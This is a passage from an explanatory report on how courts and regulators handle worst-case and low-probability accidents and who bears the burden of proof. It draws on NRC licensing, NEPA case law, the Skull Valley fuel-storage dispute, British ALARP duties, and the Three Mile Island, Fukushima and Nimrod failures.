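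A worst-case requirement is hard to limit because any imagined accident can be made worse. If a tanker loses all its oil, for example, someone can add a hurricane or a second tanker. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) complained that the requirement had led courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the ordinary NEPA standard for deciding which effects deserve discussion. In its final amendment, the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) rescinded the requirement. Agencies still had to evaluate low-probability catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture".

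This threshold works like a burden of production, because an agency can ignore a catastrophe until somebody has scientific evidence for it. Critics of the change feared that agencies would dismiss whole areas of uncertainty by finding no credible evidence in them. That is a serious problem for a new technology, because perhaps nobody has studied its dangers yet. But the old rule gave agencies no good way to choose among invented disasters.

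The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, kept demanding worst-case analyses after 1986. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) explains that the court held the duty did not depend on the council's regulation. One dispute concerned a ski resort planned for a national forest in Washington State and its effect on mule deer. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, holding that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. It explained that earlier cases had only required agencies to describe environmental effects, even very uncertain ones. An agency must therefore still describe effects when the science is unsettled, but it has some freedom in how it describes the uncertainty.

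### What makes an accident "remote and speculative"?

Two months before *Robertson*, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, decided how this reasoning applied to severe reactor accidents. The Limerick plant is 25 miles from Philadelphia. The NRC had studied severe accidents there but refused to consider design changes to make them less harmful, such as a filtered containment vent. Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, sued.

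Judge Becker (1989), writing for the court, rejected three defences. The NRC first argued that a plant that satisfied the safety law needed no further study under NEPA. Becker replied that Congress had told agencies to comply with NEPA "to the fullest extent possible", and that nothing in the safety law exempted the NRC. The NRC's second defence was a policy statement that excluded the design changes from individual licensing cases. Becker held that a policy statement was not a binding rule, and that the risk varied between plants with the number of people living nearby. About seven million people were expected to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000.

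Finally, the NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were "remote and speculative", which both sides accepted as a valid reason to exclude them. But the NRC itself had never made that finding. It had said only that existing plants posed "no undue risk", and a risk can be acceptable without being negligible. The NRC had also spent $50 million studying severe accidents and required evacuation plans for them. Becker thought this conduct fitted poorly with the lawyers' claim. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit had drawn the opposite conclusion from the research, reasoning that the NRC still regarded such accidents as highly improbable until the research showed otherwise.

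James Asselstine, an NRC commissioner, had dissented when the commission declined to review the case. He cited an NRC estimate of a "50-50" chance of an accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within 20 years. With about 100 reactors running, that implies one such accident in roughly 2,900 reactor-years, or about a 0.7 per cent chance for a single reactor over the 20 years. An accident can therefore seem remote in each licensing case even when the industry as a whole has an even chance of one.

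Becker did let the NRC leave out a separate analysis of sabotage. The NRC's staff had said that nobody could yet estimate the probability of sabotage, and that the added risk fell within the uncertainty of the accident estimates. Limerick Ecology Action had not produced enough evidence to the contrary.

The two outcomes show that "remote and speculative" combines two ideas. A remote event is improbable, while a speculative one is an event whose probability can't be estimated from the available evidence. Engineers had learned to estimate the probability of a core melt, so the NRC could not easily call it speculative. Sabotage might have been more likely than a core melt, but the NRC could leave it out because nobody knew how to estimate its probability. If courts accept ignorance as a sufficient reason for leaving out a risk, an agency that knows less about the risk has less to explain.

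### Terrorism and used fuel

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, opponents of several nuclear projects asked the NRC to study terrorism under NEPA. It refused, partly because it thought an attack "too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of agency action". The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a case about storing used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The court said the NRC was taking extensive measures against such attacks, so it could not reasonably call them too remote to discuss. It also held that an agency can assess a risk in words when it can't put a number on it. The NRC then studied an attack on the storage site, found no significant impact and kept its approval.

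In 2009 the Third Circuit reached the opposite result for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. Judge Roth and her colleagues held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist's independent act breaks the connection. They added that the NRC had already considered sabotage in its general study of licence renewals. On this view the probability of an attack hardly matters, because the law assigns the harm to the attacker. Assigning harm this way is sensible for deciding who should pay damages, but it seems less suitable for deciding what the public should know before a plant opens, because the choice of site and design affects how much harm an attacker can do.

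*New York v. NRC* (2012) concerned used fuel that stays at a plant after the reactor has closed. The NRC had found that plants could store it safely for 60 years after their licences expired, and that a permanent repository would be available when necessary. The D.C. Circuit overturned both findings and required the NRC to consider what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. It also found that the NRC had relied too much on past leaks from the storage pools instead of assessing future ones, and had considered the low probability of pool fires but not their consequences. The court held that an agency may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero, which is much stricter than its position on Class 9 accidents in 1975.

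### The Boston laboratory

In the early 2000s Boston University planned a laboratory in the city's South End for research on some of the world's most dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for much of it. The university's first environmental report used an anthrax release as its worst case and concluded that the danger to the public was negligible.

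Anthrax can be deadly, but it doesn't spread readily from person to person, so it was a poor bounding case for a laboratory that would also handle contagious diseases. Suppose an accident infects ten people. If they infect nobody else, the total stays at ten. If each patient infects two others, the total after five further rounds is

10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 630

If each patient infects only 1.2 others, perhaps because fewer people live nearby, the total is about 99. A contagious pathogen can therefore change both the size of the worst case and how sites compare.

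Residents sued under Massachusetts's environmental law, which resembles NEPA. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the state's highest court held that the state had acted arbitrarily in certifying the report, because the report had not analysed the release of a contagious pathogen or whether such a release would do less damage in a less crowded place.

By then NIH had drafted a second assessment covering four viruses, including Ebola and monkeypox. It still left out SARS and pandemic influenza, which spread through the air between people. The state asked the National Research Council, part of the US national academies, to review the draft. The council found in 2007 that the analysis was not "sound and credible", had not adequately developed worst-case scenarios, and did not support a proper comparison of sites. The council did not conclude that the laboratory would be unsafe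 in Boston.

NIH published the redone study in 2012. It covered 13 pathogens, including SARS and the 1918 influenza virus, and compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one. The scenarios included needle injuries, a leaking centrifuge, an earthquake and deliberate attacks. NIH again found that the risk to the public was very low, and a federal judge upheld the study in 2013. The law had made NIH examine the pathogens for which the location mattered, without requiring the university to move the laboratory.

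### The law since 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its general NEPA regulations in 2025, including the successor to its 1986 rule on unlikely catastrophes. Federal agencies now rely on the act, court decisions and their own procedures. This changes less for the NRC than for most agencies, because Becker had already held that the council's regulations bound the NRC only where it had adopted them. The act, as amended in 2023, refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. It requires new research only if that research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable.

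In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies. It held that an agency approving a railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. It also said that courts should not overturn an approval because of a flawed environmental statement unless there is reason to think the agency might otherwise have decided differently. A group like Limerick Ecology Action could probably still object that an agency's lawyers were defending a finding the agency had never made, but winning that argument might not stop the project.

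The NRC is also relying more on general findings. Its rules now include the results of an environmental study for new reactors, which separates effects common to many projects from those that must be studied for each project. The presidential order of May 2025 that asked the NRC for numerical safety thresholds also directed it to revise its environmental rules. The Supreme Court approved general findings in 1983 for the long-term storage of nuclear waste, but Becker refused to extend that reasoning to severe accidents, because their consequences depend heavily on where the plant is. Opponents could use his argument against a rule that treated severe accidents as alike at every site, though a court would now have to give the NRC's judgement more weight.

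## Who must prove that the worst case is covered?

A safety licence, unlike an environmental statement, requires someone to persuade the regulator that the plant can survive an accident or that the accident is too unlikely to matter. In the United States, the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* gives the applicant this burden unless the presiding officer, usually a three-member licensing board, orders otherwise. The rule also covers "the proponent of an order", so the NRC's staff has the burden when it tries to fine a company or suspend its licence.

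### What an objector has to bring

To get a hearing under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 2.309, an objector must file a "contention", a specific statement of what is wrong with the application. Naming a possible accident isn't enough. The objector has a burden of production, which means identifying the disputed part of the application and supplying facts or expert opinion that show a genuine dispute about something that matters to the licence. If the board admits the contention, the objector must support it with evidence at the hearing, but the applicant still has to persuade the board. For hearings about storing more used fuel at reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) states explicitly that the applicant bears the "risk of non-persuasion" and that whoever asks for a full hearing must show why one is necessary.

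The NRC tightened its test for admitting contentions in 1989, after boards had spent months or years on some that had little support. In the two-tank case, a board would probably admit a surveyor's statement that the shared slab had moved, if the statement cited the page where the operator treats the two failures as independent.

The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. The applicant must show "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit refused to read this phrase as requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In 2009 opponents of extending the Oyster Creek plant's licence argued that its owner had to show with 95 per cent confidence that a corroded steel containment was still thick enough. The NRC's commissioners replied that reasonable assurance depends on technical judgement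 and compliance with the NRC's rules, and does not correspond to 95 per cent or any other percentage.

If an operator's tanks are 70 per cent likely to be independent, a board might well decide that a 30 per cent chance of being wrong is too high for "reasonable assurance".

Objectors also can't challenge a regulation in an individual hearing unless they get a waiver. Under 10 CFR 2.335, they must show that special circumstances would keep the regulation from serving its purpose. Otherwise, they have to petition the NRC to change the regulation for everyone, as Parillo did over the dose limits. This restriction applies to any worst case that the NRC has fixed by rule. For example, an objector may argue that an applicant has miscalculated the cladding temperature after a large pipe break, but not that the limit of 2,200°F is too high.

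Without the bar on challenging rules, every applicant would have to defend the same limits before each new board. But the bar also protects outdated rules. In 1980, opponents of restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island wanted better protection against hydrogen. The NRC's hydrogen rule assumed far less of the gas than the accident at the neighboring reactor had produced the year before. The commissioners still refused to let the opponents challenge the rule, and allowed them to raise the issue only by describing a credible accident in which burning hydrogen would damage the containment and cause radiation doses above the siting limits.

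### Fighter jets over Skull Valley

The dispute over Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of electricity companies, illustrates these rules. In June 1997 the consortium applied to store used reactor fuel on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. It planned to stand up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks, each nearly 20 feet tall, in the open. About 7,000 F-16 flights a year passed down the valley on their way to a military training range, and the State of Utah objected that a jet might crash into the casks.

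Utah first had to meet its burden of production. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003) recounts that the opponents filed about 125 contentions, many of which the board dismissed before trial. Utah lost its point about cruise missiles because it could not name one that had strayed more than a mile from its flight path. It lost its point about airliners and private planes because its expert offered no concrete analysis to counter the applicant's. Its point about F-16s went to trial.

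The applicant could then show either that a crash was too unlikely to consider or that it would do no serious harm. The board asked the commissioners whether the cut-off frequency was 1 in 10 million a year, as for reactors, or 1 in a million. In 2001 they chose 1 in a million, because damage to a cask would do less harm than damage to a reactor. Under the stricter cut-off, the applicant would apparently have conceded that it had to design for a crash.

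At the trial in 2002, both sides used the NRC's standard formula for the yearly probability of a crash:

P = C × N × A / w

C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N the number of flights a year, A the effective area of the site in square miles, and w the width of the airway in miles. With rounded values close to the ones the board adopted, this gives

0.000000027 × 7,000 × 0.13 / 6 ≈ 0.000004

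or about 4 in a million. The applicant's own figures also gave it trouble under this formula, so it proposed a fifth factor. It argued that the pilot of a failing F-16 would still be in control 90 per cent of the time, and in 95 per cent of those cases would steer away from the casks before ejecting. Multiplying the two gives 85.5 per cent, which would reduce 4 in a million to about 0.6 in a million.

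The applicant relied on Air Force accident reports and the opinion of three former senior officers to argue that pilots about to crash would steer away from the site. The NRC's staff supported the applicant. Utah's expert, a former F-16 pilot who had flown more than 150 missions on the range, pointed to accidents in which pilots had not followed their training. In March 2003 the board accepted that the estimated crash probability could in principle be reduced to account for pilots steering away, but it rejected the applicant's reduction as "insufficiently proven". It put the probability of a crash at the site at more than four times the limit. Utah did not have to prove that pilots would fail to steer away, because the burden was on the applicant to prove that they would succeed in at least three crashes out of four.

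The board said the applicant could renew its case by persuading the Air Force to change its flights or by showing that the casks would survive a crash. The applicant had left evidence about the casks out of its original case, apparently because it expected to win on the low probability of a crash. It then submitted test data and computer simulations, and the board held a 16-day closed hearing in 2004.

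The applicant again had the burden, but it now had to show only that the chance of a crash breaking open a cask's inner canister was less than 1 in a million a year. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005), two of the three judges found that it had shown this. They concluded that a canister would survive any F-16 crash below a certain speed and angle, and that more than 80 per cent of crashes would meet that condition. If 80 per cent of crashes do no damage, a yearly crash probability of 4 in a million means a 0.8 in a million chance of a broken canister. At 74 per cent, the chance would be just above the limit.

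The majority admitted that the figure passed only marginally. They were partly reassured by factors the calculation had left out, such as off-centre hits and the chance that a pilot would steer away. So a claim that was too weak to win the case in 2003 still helped the applicant a little in 2005. Judge Lam dissented because he found too many gaps in the crash data, the curve-fitting and the knowledge of how stainless steel behaves once it starts to deform permanently.

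All three judges applied the same burden of proof but disagreed about how much doubt to accept when a result only narrowly meets the limit. Lam's view seems to fit the purpose of the burden better, since small changes in a fitted curve could have turned the pass into a failure. The majority could reply that the applicant had to prove only that the limit was probably met, and that requiring an extra margin would impose a stricter limit than the commissioners had chosen.

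In September 2005 the commissioners rejected Utah's final appeals and authorised the licence by three votes to one (NRC, 2005). The following year the Interior Department refused to approve the lease and the transport plans, and the consortium never built the site.

### After the licence

Once a plant has its licence, the burden largely moves to the regulator. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC may order a change to a licensed reactor only if its analysis shows a substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost. The NRC doesn't have to show this if the plant violates its licence or the regulations, if the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining adequate protection. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

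Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, and a $20 million modification would halve that chance. Over the 30 years the plant has left, the modification would prevent expected damage of

30 × 0.000025 × $10 billion = $7.5 million

On these figures the NRC could not justify the modification under the cost test. It would have to find other benefits or use one of the exceptions.

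The exceptions are narrower than they look. In 2015 the NRC's staff told Exelon, the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, that certain safety valves did not comply with the rules because they might stick open after water passed through them. The staff had accepted the valves years earlier. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's senior manager sided with the company. The staff had changed its view of what compliance required without finding a factual mistake in the earlier approval.

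Companies reasonably want this protection because they spend billions on a plant, relying on what the regulator accepted. But engineers learn much of what they know about accidents from operating plants, so the burden moves to the regulator at about the time new evidence starts to appear, while the company still holds most of it. If a survey discovered after the plant opened that the slab under the two tanks was moving, a rule like this could leave both tanks where they were.

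### The British duty

British law keeps the burden on the operator. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the duty lasts as long as the work does. A nuclear operator must also review its safety case about every ten years.

In a criminal trial under the Act, the prosecutor must prove that the employer exposed people to a real risk, not a trivial or fanciful one. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, though only on the balance of probabilities. If the court can't decide whether more was reasonably practicable, it must convict. In 2008 the House of Lords held that the prosecutor needn't specify what the employer should have done differently.

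This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecutor normally has to prove everything. In 2002 a defendant argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because an employer chooses to run a hazardous business and knows better than anyone what precautions it considered.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The ALARP test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", follows the same reasoning.

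The courts have never said what ratio of cost to benefit counts as gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, has suggested that costs might have to exceed benefits by a factor of about 2 where the public faces a low risk and about 10 where it faces a high one. In the reactor example, the modification costs about 2.7 times as much as the damage it prevents. If the appropriate factor were 3 or more, a British operator could not justify omitting the modification, even though the American regulator could not justify ordering it.

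### Piper Alpha and Seveso

The British offshore industry took on a similar duty after the Piper Alpha fire of 6 July 1988. A maintenance crew had removed a relief valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms, and 167 men died. The year before, an internal report at Occidental, the operator, had warned that a fire fed by those pipelines would be almost impossible to fight. Managers had considered such a fire too unlikely to need more protection.

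Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform shortly before the fire, but Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He also thought that detailed regulations encouraged companies to comply with each rule instead of looking for the hazards of their own platforms. He wanted every operator to assess its major hazards systematically and set out the results in a safety case. The safety case was meant first to assure the company itself that its operations were safe, and only second to convince the regulator, though Cullen believed that workers and the public were entitled to that demonstration too.

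Under the regulations that followed in 1992, an operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and it may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. Cullen didn't leave the choice of accidents entirely to the operator. He wanted each platform to have a refuge where people could survive a fire until they escaped. HSE guidance then set an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on the frequency of accidents that would destroy the refuge too soon.

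European law places a comparable duty on the operators of chemical sites. The 2012 Seveso directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical works contaminated with dioxin in 1976, requires the operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances to write a safety report. In it, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. The operator must also be ready to prove this to the authorities at any time.

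But under the directive, an existing site can keep operating without official acceptance of each revised report. The authority examines the report, tells the operator its conclusions, and must prohibit operation if the safety measures are "seriously deficient". A site with a mediocre report therefore stays open unless the authority can show that the deficiency is serious, whereas an offshore operator with an equally mediocre safety case can't start. Placing the burden of proof on the operator has much more effect when the plant must stay shut until the operator meets it.

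### When the regulator must prove the risk first

American workplace law places the burden of proof on the regulator. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. OSHA knew that much higher exposures caused cancer but had little direct evidence about exposures below 10 parts per million. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and set the lowest limit it considered feasible.

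In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left a significant risk. He wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them.

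Justice Marshall, dissenting for four justices, objected that workers would now bear the consequences of whatever scientists did not yet know. OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again. The limit was better supported because of the Court's demand, but workers waited nine years for it.

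Requiring an agency to prove a danger makes sense when it wants to restrict thousands of existing businesses on thin evidence, because it could otherwise impose large costs by assuming the danger. The requirement suits rare catastrophes much less well. OSHA could eventually use the medical records of workers who had breathed benzene, but a regulator who had to prove that two tanks would fail together could wait centuries for evidence, and might get it only from the accident itself.

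### Should the applicant have the burden?

An operator usually knows more about its plant than anyone else, and the burden of proof affects what it tries to find out. If the regulator had to prove that the tanks could fail together, the operator might be better off never surveying the slab. An operator that bears the burden has a reason to pay for the survey, because it can lose the licence if the question goes unanswered. Private Fuel Storage submitted its full evidence on the casks only after it had lost the argument about probability.

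The cost of mistakes also matters. Suppose that licensing a dangerous plant would do 50 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, a board should grant the licence only if the probability q that the plant is safe satisfies

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 50

so q must exceed 50/51, or about 98 per cent. A standard of "more likely than not" makes sense by itself only if the two mistakes are equally bad. The NRC compensates by making applicants prove something demanding, such as survival of a large pipe break together with the worst single failure. This works for accidents that a rule describes. If no rule describes the accident, the pessimism has to come from the board's reading of "reasonable assurance".

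Applicants object that they can't prove a negative, such as that no accident is missing from their list. The test for contentions answers much of this objection, because Utah had to support each accident it raised. A fixed cut-off also helps, because the applicant can then know when it has done enough. The objection is much stronger where a regulator asks for completeness without giving a cut-off or a test for it.

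Delay is also a problem. More than eight years passed between the Skull Valley application and the commissioners' final vote. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the reactor owner Constellation, complaining that his industry was answering "silly questions, not the important ones". The law firm Orrick argued in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings sometimes dragged on over issues with little effect on safety. The Skull Valley hearings don't fit that complaint very well. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board attributed much of the extra time in the second phase to the NRC staff's questions and the applicant's need for time to answer them, and thought that the record was better for it. But waiting also carried risk, because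 the used fuel stayed at reactors around the country, and nobody had to show that it was safer there than at Skull Valley, where F-16s flew overhead.

The most serious difficulty is that a regulator may depend on the applicant's analysis. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant protects the public only if somebody can tell when the proof is bad. The NRC's staff reviewed the Skull Valley application for three years, during which the applicant amended it 19 times, and still supported the argument that pilots would steer away from the site. The board rejected that argument after Utah brought in a pilot as its own expert. A state government can afford such an expert, but a few neighbours usually can't.

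### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US and British governments now want faster decisions. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. It also gives the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

The NRC published its final rule on contested hearings on 3 November 2026, and the rule applies to cases the agency announces from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't raise the basic test for admitting a contention, and that the NRC dropped a proposal that would have made objectors argue the merits before admission. But an objector must now identify the legal requirement at issue and say whether the application omits something or handles it inadequately. The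 NRC said the licensing standards stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

The timing may matter more than these formal requirements. Hearings generally used to begin after the staff had finished its review. The NRC said in its proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), that it expected many more applications and that its old schedules would usually exceed the new deadlines. A hearing will now start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. An objector may therefore have to argue its case before the staff's questions expose the weak points in the application. After a set date, anyone raising a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

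In October 2026 the NRC also finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test results from reactors built under Energy Department and military programmes. Applicants must still show that they meet every requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor. Critics feared that the NRC would rely on other agencies' judgement, but the NRC denied that it would. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported heavy staff losses at the NRC. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House wanted to cut almost 200 more posts.

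The NRC is also narrowing its outside review. Under a rule of 17 November 2026, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer automatically receive applications to renew licences. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The larger rewrite of the reactor licensing rules remains a proposal. In POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said he hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which would miss the order's November deadline.

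In Britain, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published its Nuclear Regulatory Review in November 2025, with 47 recommendations. It complained that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to ONR's summary of the findings in nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). It also criticised projects that used specially designed bolts and cranes where ordinary commercial ones would do, according to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*. The burden of proof may be partly responsible, because an operator that has to prove it could not reasonably have done more has good reason to lengthen its safety case or buy specially designed equipment, especially if nobody will say what ratio of cost to benefit is enough.

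The taskforce wanted clearer rules on which risks are tolerable and which precautions are proportionate. Such rules would change how much an operator has to prove, but the burden of proof would stay with the operator. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and promised in *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

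Only 10 of the 47 had advanced significantly by late September 2026, according to a think tank's finding reported by Wangmo (2026) in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Some of the promised clarifications, including those on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR has meanwhile published a policy on "relevant good practice", the established standards inspectors use to judge whether an operator has done enough. ONR emphasises that these standards are not law, which should make it easier for an operator to justify a different approach. ONR's consultation on its revised safety assessment principles closed on 18 September, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

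## What happened when accidents outside the analysis occurred?

A company can satisfy the authority that approves its analysis and still prepare for the wrong accidents. This happened before the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The mistakes were of several kinds. An analyst can leave a scenario off the list, dismiss one that someone has already described, make a wrong assumption inside a listed scenario, or write a safety case to confirm what everyone already believes.

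### A small leak at Three Mile Island

When the NRC reviewed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it paid most attention to the rupture of a large cooling pipe. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that applicants had to analyse only accidents with a single failure.

The rules also failed to cover a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The relief valve did not count as safety equipment because a block valve behind it could close the same line, and the block valve did not count because the relief valve stood in front of it. So neither valve had to meet the NRC's design criteria.

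On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened, as it should have, and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically. Because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, the water level there rose even while the reactor was losing water. The operators feared that the system was filling up completely and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. About half of the fuel melted, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

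NRC inspectors argued that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedure for a loss of coolant. But the operators didn't know they were losing coolant, more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the commission found the procedures misleading.

The Reactor Safety Study had already found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe break and capable of the same consequences. The commission wrote that, on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected" within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power and the operators closed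 the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another electricity company also saw the danger, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island.

Thomas Pigford, one of the commissioners, stressed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that experts had analysed and predicted this type of accident. He meant this as a reason not to develop new fears about reactors because of the accident. The prediction shows that engineers understood the physics, but it makes the licensing process look worse, because the NRC had published the study and then made no systematic use of it.

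The accident also showed that a large pipe break, though it drains water faster than a small leak, was not the bounding case for hydrogen. The plant's owner had told the NRC, and the NRC had agreed, that even a large break would not produce a significant concentration of hydrogen in the containment for weeks. In the first ten hours of this much smaller leak, steam reacted with the hot cladding and made enough hydrogen to burn and raise the pressure in the containment by 28 pounds per square inch.

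### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. By 2009 it had raised the figure to 6.1 metres. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea. Japanese guidelines also did not require designers to plan for a long loss of alternating-current power, on the expectation that workers would soon restore the power lines or the emergency generators.

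In 2002 a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this warning to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The company's managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011.

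Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. Twelve of the plant's 13 generators stopped supplying power, most because seawater flooded them and others because it flooded their switchboards. Three reactor cores melted.

If each of the 12 generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all 12 would fail together once in 10²⁴ attempts. One wave disabled all 12 because so much of the electrical equipment stood in basements. An analyst could have found this weakness without predicting the height of the tsunami, by asking what would happen if water got into the basements for any reason.

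In 2012, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed TEPCO and its regulators for putting off precautions they knew about. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that describes "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the Japanese system before the accident.

TEPCO's defenders can say that the 2008 figure came from a disputed assumption about where earthquakes could occur, and that asking experts to check it was reasonable. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court also found that the government was not liable for failing to order better defences. The real tsunami was much larger than the calculated one and came from a different direction, so the majority thought a sea wall designed from the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped it. One judge dissented, partly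 because watertight buildings could have protected the equipment.

The dissent seems stronger on this point. TEPCO could have moved some switchboards uphill while the experts argued, without committing to an expensive wall. The postponement also let the plant keep running on the old figure until somebody could establish the new one. That was an odd way to assign the burden of proof, since TEPCO was the party that wanted to run the plant.

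### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod designated XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot air pipe. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

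BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined their work in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

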